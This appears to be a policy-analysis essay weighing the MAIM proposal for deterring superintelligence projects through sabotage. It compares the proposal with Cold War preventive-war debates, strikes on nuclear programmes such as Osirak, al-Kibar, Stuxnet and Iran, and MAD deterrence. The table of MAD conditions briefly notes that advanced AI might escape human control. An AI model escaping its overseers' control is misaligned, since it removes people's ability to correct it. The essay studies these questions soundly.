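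Russell's later accounts don't settle the matter. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it", but he then described a threat of war. He wrote in his autobiography that he had forgotten the episode until Marseille published the letter in 1954. Perkins doubts this, because Russell's 1953 denial referred to a 1951 letter in which he had admitted hoping that threats would work. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, while Blitz thinks Russell was tired of the question and muddled his answers.

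The controversy also outlasted the American nuclear monopoly. Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's "recent statements" on preventive war, after comments he had made on an American lecture tour.

### Advocates closer to power

Some people with influence in Washington were more hawkish than Russell. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, advised the American government on nuclear weapons. He reportedly said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark comes from a *Life* magazine article published after his death, so the wording may not be exact. Blitz contrasts von Neumann's position with Russell's because, under von Neumann's, no Soviet concession would have prevented the bombing.

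In the summer of 1950, while American troops were fighting in Korea, two officials publicly called for war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston on 25 August that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. Days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air Force's war college, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

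Historians have found that the idea had more support in private. Gentile writes that it influenced American planning after 1945, although leaders were often "cryptic" about it because it went against the ideal of never striking first. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) traces how the fear of losing the nuclear advantage affected American strategy between 1949 and 1954. H-Diplo/ISSF, a review forum for historians, describes him as arguing that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows the question to 1955.

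Perkins probably goes too far when he says that the Defense Department advocated unconditional preventive war from 1946 to 1950. His evidence is a set of secret plans, such as BROILER and TROJAN, for fighting a war if one broke out. Military staffs routinely write such plans for wars that nobody intends to start.

The US government continued to consider preventive war after Eisenhower became president in 1953. That year, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle recommended what amounted to an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, according to Gilbert's radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. In September, Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment.

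### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

On 31 January 1950, Truman asked for a review of American objectives "in peace and war" in light of the Soviet bomb, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*. His advisers finished the resulting paper, NSC 68, in April. They considered a deliberate war against the Soviet Union but advised against it. They thought an atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but that the Kremlin would probably not surrender and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

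In passages that Blitz quotes, NSC 68 added that many Americans would find a surprise attack "repugnant", that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that Western Europeans in particular would doubt that the war was just. It also warned that a satisfactory international order would be hard to build afterwards. NSC 68 rejected preventive war but kept the option of preemption, saying that the United States should try to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

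In 1949 and 1950, the military objection was probably decisive on its own. The 1949 Harmon report questioned whether atomic bombing could defeat the Soviet Union and warned that an attack could rally the Soviet people behind their government. It was also doubtful that bombers could reach their targets. Lackey describes a 1947 exercise in which nearly half the bomber force failed to take off, and a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in which no bomber completed its mission as planned. Russell seems to have known none of this. When a questioner at Westminster asked why he expected a short war, he said that people who knew had told him so.

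The other major military problem was that Western Europe was vulnerable to the Soviet army. Lackey suspects that Russell's ultimatum alone might have prompted the Soviets to occupy it. An occupation would have imposed the Soviet rule that the plan was meant to prevent.

The shortage of bombs was over by Eisenhower's time, so it cannot explain why he rejected preventive war. His first general statement of security policy, NSC 162/2 of October 1953, relied on the ability to retaliate over a long contest. In a policy paper of late 1954, his administration wrote that the United States and its allies should "reject the concept of preventive war". Eisenhower also saw no use in winning such a war. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a ruined, starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

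*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's released files, gives Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for their restraint. Eisenhower's refusal partly supports this, since the United States no longer lacked bombs. But by then the Soviet Union had bombs too, and could easily have reached America's allies with them. Morality and fear of retaliation both favoured restraint, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

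American leaders also had an alternative to war. George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed the policy of containment, argued that the Soviet leaders thought history was on their side and were therefore in no hurry. He thought the West could resist their expansion patiently and wait for them to change. He warned that blustering threats might leave them unable to back down without losing face. Blitz thinks Russell weakened his case by never answering this argument.

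These objections apply unevenly to attacks on AI projects. Few people would have the same moral qualms about ruining a training run as about destroying a city, and a government could sabotage a run secretly without asking its allies. The danger to Western Europe is more relevant, since a nuclear-armed country whose AI project has been attacked could retaliate against a different target. Kennan's argument for patience would be a poor guide if an intelligence recursion could give one state a permanent advantage within months.

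### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. War is costly, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. One reason states sometimes fail to reach one is a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. A declining state might then choose to fight now, even if nobody is about to attack it, because it expects to have to accept a much worse peace later.

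In an example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, indefinitely. The leader would win a war now with probability 0.7, but its chance will fall to 0.3 next period and stay there. War settles the division for good and leaves each side worse off by 0.1 of the prize per period. Both states value each period at 0.9 of the one before, so a steady income of 1 per period is worth 10 in total.

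For the leader, war now is worth:

(0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = **6.0**

In the best available peace, the leader takes the whole prize this period. From next period onwards, its rival could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period from war and would not settle for less. This leaves the leader with at most 0.4 per period, so peace is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = **4.6**

The leader therefore attacks, although both sides would do better under a binding agreement. If the rival could commit to leaving the leader 0.56 per period from next period, the leader would do slightly better than in war, and the rival would get about 4.0 in total, twice what it could expect from a war now. But next period the rival could get 0.6 per period by fighting and only 0.44 by keeping its promise, so the leader has no reason to trust it.

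If the leader's cost of war rises to 0.4, war is worth (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ 0.1 = 3.0, which is less than the 4.6 available in peace. Peace is still not guaranteed, because the leader will accept it only if it expects to keep at least 0.22 per period later on, and its rival might offer less. But both sides could now accept a settlement that doesn't depend on an unenforceable promise.

This helps explain the disagreement of 1950. General Anderson and NSC 68 could agree that Soviet power was growing yet reach opposite conclusions because they differed greatly on how harmful a war would be. The harm to the United States should include the possible loss of Western Europe and the moral and political consequences of attacking first.

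In MAIM, the state with the motive to attack is usually the one behind in AI. Fearon's argument still applies, because that state expects its position to get worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disable, which would mean that an attacker would lose little by acting. But in the illustration war settles the matter permanently, whereas a state can rebuild a datacentre. If sabotage brings only a delay, it is worth less than in the illustration, and the saboteur may have to take the risk again.

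A state could also avoid war by making its promises enforceable. Russell hoped that international control of atomic energy would do this. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for something similar from the verification of AI projects. They argue that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations.

### Self-defence or aggression?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

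Supporters of preventive war in 1950 used a similar argument. NSC 68 reports their view that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world, so Americans should act accordingly. General Anderson denied that he was advocating preventive war because he too thought the country was already at war. If a rival's growing strength counts as an attack, any attack on that rival can be called self-defence.

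The traditional legal test is much stricter. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, formulated it in the 1840s after British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Blitz quotes Webster as requiring a danger "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means or moment for deliberation". The danger from an unfinished AI system would not normally meet this standard.

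Hendrycks and Khoja can more plausibly invoke self-defence than Matthews or Anderson could. In 1950 the United States was the stronger nuclear power, and a preventive war would have preserved its superiority. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for sole superintelligence could be trying to stop anyone from becoming dominant, including a country much stronger than itself. It could also be facing a threat to its survival, whereas the Soviet bomb at first threatened only to make the United States less secure.

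That claim depends on the forecast that sole control of superintelligence would be decisive. Russell's case for early action also depended on a forecast. In April 1948 he thought a lasting division of the world between the two blocs, without a world war, was desirable but unlikely, and in 1952 he still put the odds of war at six to four. That division is roughly what happened. Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the chances of peaceful coexistence when he wrote to Marseille. Someone considering an attack on an AI project could make the same mistake by assuming that the only alternative to attacking is disaster, when both sides might still manage to avoid it.

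Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments recognise the danger, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The history of preventive war gives this expectation limited support. Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war even as the Soviet Union acquired atomic and then hydrogen bombs. In 2002, however, the Bush administration claimed a right to anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of an enemy attack, and it invaded Iraq the following year. Blitz notes that Canada and many other countries that had supported the war in Afghanistan rejected the justification for invading Iraq. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might likewise persuade its own officials, but not its allies, that it was acting in self-defence.

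## What happened when states considered or carried out attacks on nuclear programmes?

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM resembles American action against Iran more than it resembles MAD. If so, its closest precedents are attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped. American plans to attack China's nuclear programme are among the best documented.

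### China, 1960–64

Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 that China would build nuclear weapons. In January 1963, President Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials did a good deal of planning, though other historians still doubt that Kennedy was pressing for a strike.

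In April 1963 the heads of the American armed services listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. These ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to harsher measures, which included sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional bombing of the nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon on a "selected" Chinese target. They also listed a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border. But General Curtis LeMay wrote in the covering memo that overt military force was "unrealistic". China might sign a treaty under duress and then break it, and an American attack was likely to bring retaliation. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

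The Americans therefore approached the Soviet Union. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May, without success. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said a bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He also did not want other communists to hear that he had been plotting with Washington against China.

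William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, reports that Foster also spoke of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing arranged with Moscow. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a plant as distant as Baotou, but the US and Taiwan still agreed to set up a planning group. By December the American military had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that the planners suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

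Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first civilian official to analyse in detail what an attack on China's nuclear programme would achieve. He wrote two studies. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power, because the United States could strike China without China being able to strike back. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack might gain "some time", perhaps four or five years, but that China would then probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that the United States might not have found all the targets.

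Johnson was more right about the targets than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. They mistook the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor, but it made a uranium compound used in enrichment. They also thought that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou intact. On 26 August 1964 American intelligence predicted that China would not test a bomb that year, but China tested one on 16 October.

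A month before China's nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it would be better to let it happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and the president agreed. They left open the options of attacking during a war with China or acting jointly with Moscow, but on 25 September the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb more or less for granted. Johnson was running for election on a peace platform and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think he also found the threat less alarming than Kennedy had.

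This is discouraging for MAIM, because the conditions for an attack were so favourable. The United States was far stronger, China had no nuclear weapons, and one president had wanted something done. But Robert Johnson's case against an attack depended on his judgement that a Chinese bomb was tolerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a rival's sole control of superintelligence would be intolerable. An official who made Johnson's argument about AI would have to persuade his government that it could survive if that judgement proved wrong.

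### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union was worried about China's nuclear programme. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a border island in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviets knew the programme unusually well because they had helped to plan part of it in the 1950s. But China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and although it had no missile that could reach Moscow, it could perhaps have hit Soviet cities and bases in the Far East.

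The Nixon administration made it known that it did not want the Soviet Union to attack China's nuclear programme. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China tested two more nuclear devices before the end of September.

Fuhrmann writes that the Soviet Union "seriously contemplated" a strike on China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant the threat. If it wanted to frighten China into talks about the border, it may well have succeeded. That would be some evidence for threatening a rival's prized project, but the concessions concerned the border, and the nuclear programme went ahead.

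### Reactors in Iraq and Syria

The campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor began more than two years before the Israeli air raid that destroyed it. France was supplying the reactor, and in April 1979 unidentified men broke into a French plant near Toulon and attached explosives to the core, three days before it was due to be shipped to Iraq. Time's *Attack* reports that the damage delayed delivery by two years and that the French blamed Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In June 1980 someone beat the head of the Iraqi programme to death in a Paris hotel, and the French suspected Mossad again. Iranian planes hit the reactor that September, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. The Israeli raid came on 7 June 1981 and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

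Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that Israel's raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. She drew on material that became available only after the American invasion of 2003. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her account of the programme before the raid, in which it was drifting, had inconsistent political support and relied on a reactor that was not well designed for making weapons. This suggests that Israel, though it knew exactly where the reactor was, probably misjudged what Iraq was doing with it.

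Estimates of the delay vary widely. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put it at up to 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), thought that the raid caused no substantial delay and may even have hastened the programme. The two estimates partly measure different effects of the raid, which closed off the plutonium route for good but also gave Saddam Hussein a reason to want a bomb sooner. Braut-Hegghammer gives more weight to the second effect, and the size of the later programme makes her view more convincing.

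Secrecy helped Iraq protect some of its nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991. American aircraft bombed the sites heavily but missed some entirely, partly because, as Fuhrmann explains, the United States did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors dismantled most of the programme after Iraq's defeat.

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 went better. It destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea was helping to build and that had not yet started operating. The intelligence was good enough that American officials later published photographs from inside the building. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, so Israel did it alone. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Syria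 never rebuilt the reactor, but civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody knows how long the bombing would have delayed the programme in peacetime.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, the proposal's model for covert sabotage, infected computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The computers had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick. It searched for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. It then occasionally changed the speed of the rotors enough to damage them, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran was producing low-enriched uranium at the time, suitable for power stations. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility, but most experts attribute the worm to them jointly.

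The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's layout, and reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Outside analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010. Some American officials later claimed that it delayed Iran by one and a half to two years. That seems too high, since Iran replaced the machines within months and kept accumulating enriched uranium. Western officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi state oil company in 2012, which may have been retaliation.

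The political scientist Jon Lindsay studied the operation in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). It took so much intelligence, engineering and testing that only a strong state could have managed it, and its effect was modest. To Lindsay, this suggested that cyberattacks favour strong states over weak ones and defenders over attackers, contrary to the popular view. He also argued that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that dares not use open force can still try a covert attack.

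Lindsay's findings only partly support MAIM. China and Russia have the resources for an operation like Stuxnet, and nuclear deterrence would give them the motive he describes for preferring one to an air strike. AI companies may also be easier to get into than Natanz was, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their security is lax. But sabotage usually has to do limited damage to go unnoticed. Stuxnet was designed to look like bad engineering, and a saboteur who wanted to stop a training run altogether would find the sabotage much harder to hide.

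### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar before the fighting stopped on 24 June.

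The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said soon afterwards that it was one to two years. Both figures are hard to check because the bombing also ended most inspections. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A September agreement to restart inspections lasted about ten weeks. European governments brought back UN sanctions. *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the agency said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the nuclear material at the bombed sites. Inspectors should normally check this kind of uranium every month.

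The agency had to rely on commercial satellite pictures. WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, published on 27 February 2026, describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan and unexplained activity at two of the bombed enrichment plants. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February. A second war began on 28 February, about eight months after the first ended, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities.

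In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 13 November the agency reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. It was especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant just before the first war, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Iranian news site Tabnak points out that the report does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

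Iran says that inspections cannot resume while President Trump threatens further attacks. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the same day that military action was no longer necessary because economic pressure was hurting Iran so badly, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. He also said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon "one way or the other".

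Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their comparison in September 2025, when the first war looked like a fairly quick success. The Iranian case now supports one part of their argument, that determined states will bomb a project that frightens them, and will do it again. But they also expect the threat of disruption to push states towards transparency and verification. In Iran the attacks drove the inspectors out, and Iran cites the threat of more attacks as its reason for keeping them out.

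### When states attack, and whether it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Using all the known cases from 1941 to 2000, they found that a state was more likely to do either if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

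Violent conflict had an estimated coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore:

2.845 ± 1.96 × 1.006 = **0.87 to 4.82**

The whole range is above zero, so the link is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for this factor. That rules out a calculation error but does not test the choice of cases.

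The finding about retaliation offers MAIM only limited support because the study left out nuclear-armed targets. It shows that fear of retaliation by missiles or terrorism has not reliably stopped attackers, but it doesn't cover fear of nuclear retaliation. The finding is also in slight tension with individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences it expected.

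Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) separated talk of attacking from actual attacks in a later article for general readers, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They found only two peacetime air strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel and both against countries it had fought in several wars. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, so they thought a strike on Iran was less likely than the newspapers suggested. That forecast has held up better than it might seem, because Iran and Israel first attacked each other openly in 2024, a year before Iran's nuclear sites were bombed.

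Their second study examined whether attacks delay the development of nuclear weapons, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, some in peacetime and some during wars. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to having a weapon, when attacks are also hardest to justify legally.

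Fuhrmann and Kreps gave reasons for doubting that an attack on Iran would work. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place, while Iran had spread its facilities out and might have hidden some. Iran also had enough of its own scientists to rebuild. After the Osirak raid, by contrast, France refused Iraq further help, and losing a foreign supplier may have hurt Iraq as much as losing the reactor.

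### Who attacks whom

Under MAIM, a state that is behind in AI would threaten a nuclear-armed state that is ahead. The table compares that situation with the main nuclear cases, most of them from Fuhrmann's survey. "Uncertain" means the target may have had a usable bomb or been very close to one.

| Date | Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | Was the attacker clearly stronger? | Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? | Did it attack? |
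|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Germany (heavy water plant in Norway) | No, but already at war | No | Yes |
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Yes | No | No |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | No | Uncertain | No |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes | Yes, at short range | No |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Yes | No | No |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | No, but already at war | No | Yes |
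| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1981 | Libya | Israel | No | Yes | No |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | No | Uncertain | No |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran | No, but already at war | No | Yes |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel | No, but already at war | Yes | Yes, and missed |
| 1991–98 | United States and allies | Iraq | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Yes | Uncertain | No |
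| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Yes | No | Yes |
| About 2009–10 | United States and Israel (Stuxnet) | Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| June 2025 | Israel and United States | Iran | Yes | No | Yes |

Outside wars already under way, every state that attacked a nuclear programme was clearly stronger than its target, and no target had nuclear weapons. The American proposals to attack the Soviet Union around 1950 fit this pattern, since nobody acted on them. Weaker states also considered attacks. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge for the strike on Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

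Iraq was the exception in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Dimona although Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. An American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq, however, so Saddam Hussein had much less to lose than a leader at peace. The missiles came nowhere near the reactor, and Israel did not retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja describe similar desperation when they suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

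No case in the table involves a nuclear-armed state attacking the project of a stronger nuclear-armed state, as MAIM requires. The Soviet Union in 1969 had a much larger arsenal than China, and Egypt, Libya and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The pattern could mean that nuclear weapons protect everything their owner values, including its AI projects. But China and Russia, unlike Libya, have nuclear arsenals that would make an American president extremely reluctant to answer a ruined datacentre with nuclear weapons, or even with a large conventional attack. The record therefore counts heavily against open strikes by a trailing power, and less heavily against deniable sabotage.

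It is also unclear how far the findings about motive apply to AI. China and the United States have not fought each other since the Korean War, so the strongest predictor of an attack, a history of violent conflict, is weak in their case. The finding about autocracy might not apply either. Most of the attackers who worried about a target's government were democracies worried about dictatorships, and a Chinese leader is unlikely to feel safer because the country about to build superintelligence is a democracy. If superintelligence threatened a rival's survival as plainly as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, fear of it might motivate an attack even without a violent history. Israel's leaders had a similar fear about Iraq, but Israel had already fought several wars by then.

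The record on delay is more favourable to MAIM than it first appears. A setback of a year or two was of little use to the United States or Israel, which wanted Iran never to have a bomb, but a state only a few months behind in AI would gain far more from it. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack sets it back nine, the attacker moves three months ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack, and the two would have to keep sabotaging each other until they agreed to stop.

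An attack is more feasible when more of the project sits in one place. Osirak and al-Kibar were single buildings, and Iraq's supplier could refuse to replace what Iraq had lost. An AI project that depends on one huge datacentre and imported chips has the same weakness, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A project that can move its work among many sites is more like Iran's nuclear programme. Timing is also a problem, because Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which would begin when the builder already had very capable AI and probably copies of it in several places. The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came much earlier, when the target had one unfinished reactor and the attacker had little proof that it was for a bomb.

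## Is a threat of sabotage the same kind of deterrence as mutual assured destruction?

Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar to keep Iraq and Syria from ever having nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a state likewise disables a rival's AI project before the rival can finish it, whereas under MAD, a state destroys an attacker's cities only after it has been attacked.

Strategists would call MAD deterrence by punishment and MAIM mostly deterrence by denial. David Abecassis applies this distinction to MAIM in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. On the MAIM escalation ladder, covert sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on datacentres are all forms of denial because they target the AI project itself. Only the top rung, broader hostilities, would punish the builder by harming things unrelated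 to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues have described the threat inconsistently. The conclusion of their paper refers to a "retaliatory response", but TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for general readers, calls the threat "preemptive sabotage". In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation". These descriptions are compatible if the bid for superintelligence counts as the offence and sabotage as the response. The September wording is still more accurate, because the builder has not yet attacked anyone when the sabotage happens.

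The threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that has just lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, and Cold War strategists worried that it might not retaliate. Sabotage, by contrast, has a benefit for the government that carries it out, because it stops the dangerous project. But that government also has far more to lose by acting, since its own cities are intact and its victim can hit back.

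MAIM also differs from MAD in timing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who wrote the RAND commentary on the proposal with two others, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He attributes the nuclear peace to secure second-strike forces, which let each side wait without losing its ability to retaliate. A state that relies on MAIM needs to be able to strike first, and loses its chance if it waits too long.

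*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, offers a way to measure what secure retaliation contributes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than:

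(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose that I is 10 and π, the chance of disarming the rival, is 0.5. The prize must then be worth more than 120 if D is 100, and more than 1,020 if D is 1,000. If π falls to 0.01 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 100,000.

In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, D drops out of the calculation. A worse disaster doesn't make waiting more attractive, because the disaster would hurt everyone and a state that waits is no safer when its rival may go ahead anyway. MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty, since rivals would sabotage a state that raced but not one that held back.

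### Seven conditions for MAD

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that they think make MAD work. They find four absent from AI deterrence and three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such objections "improperly judge MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence". The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far each condition still applies given that reply.

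| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney's verdict for AI | Does a threat of sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Absent: AI advances in small steps, with no equivalent of a missile launch | Yes, even more than MAD does, because no attack marks the moment to act |
| A visible attack | Absent: a state might hide its project, and rivals might misjudge how dangerous it is | Yes, and rivals must see the danger earlier |
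| Clear attribution | Absent: AI could imitate another country's methods | Only slightly |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain: a state might be unable to counterattack | Yes, in a different form |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: nobody has tried these attacks, and developers could rebuild or move | Yes, because the threat is only as good as the sabotage |
| Weapons that stay under their owner's control | Uncertain: advanced AI might escape human control | Partly |
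| Shared understanding of all this | Absent so far | Yes |

The reply works best against the attribution condition. Wildeford and Delaney were mainly discussing attacks by AI systems, and a commenter on their essay who defended MAIM pointed out that the proposal concerns attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a builder can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That is true, but the builder must still recognise sabotage when it happens. The makers of Stuxnet wanted Iran to blame its own engineers, and a government that blames its engineers will not learn that anyone wants it to stop.

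For sabotage, the condition about surviving a first strike means that a state must stay able to sabotage another state's AI project until that project is finished. It does not have to protect its own AI project. Mazarr expects a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked to be able to block any later attack, so the threat of sabotage could stop working just when the state making it needs it most.

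To work as a deterrent, sabotage has to succeed more completely than nuclear retaliation does. A nuclear power can do unacceptable damage by retaliating with a fraction of its missiles, but a saboteur who ruins most of a rival's datacentres may only slow the project, because the rival can move the work to those that remain.

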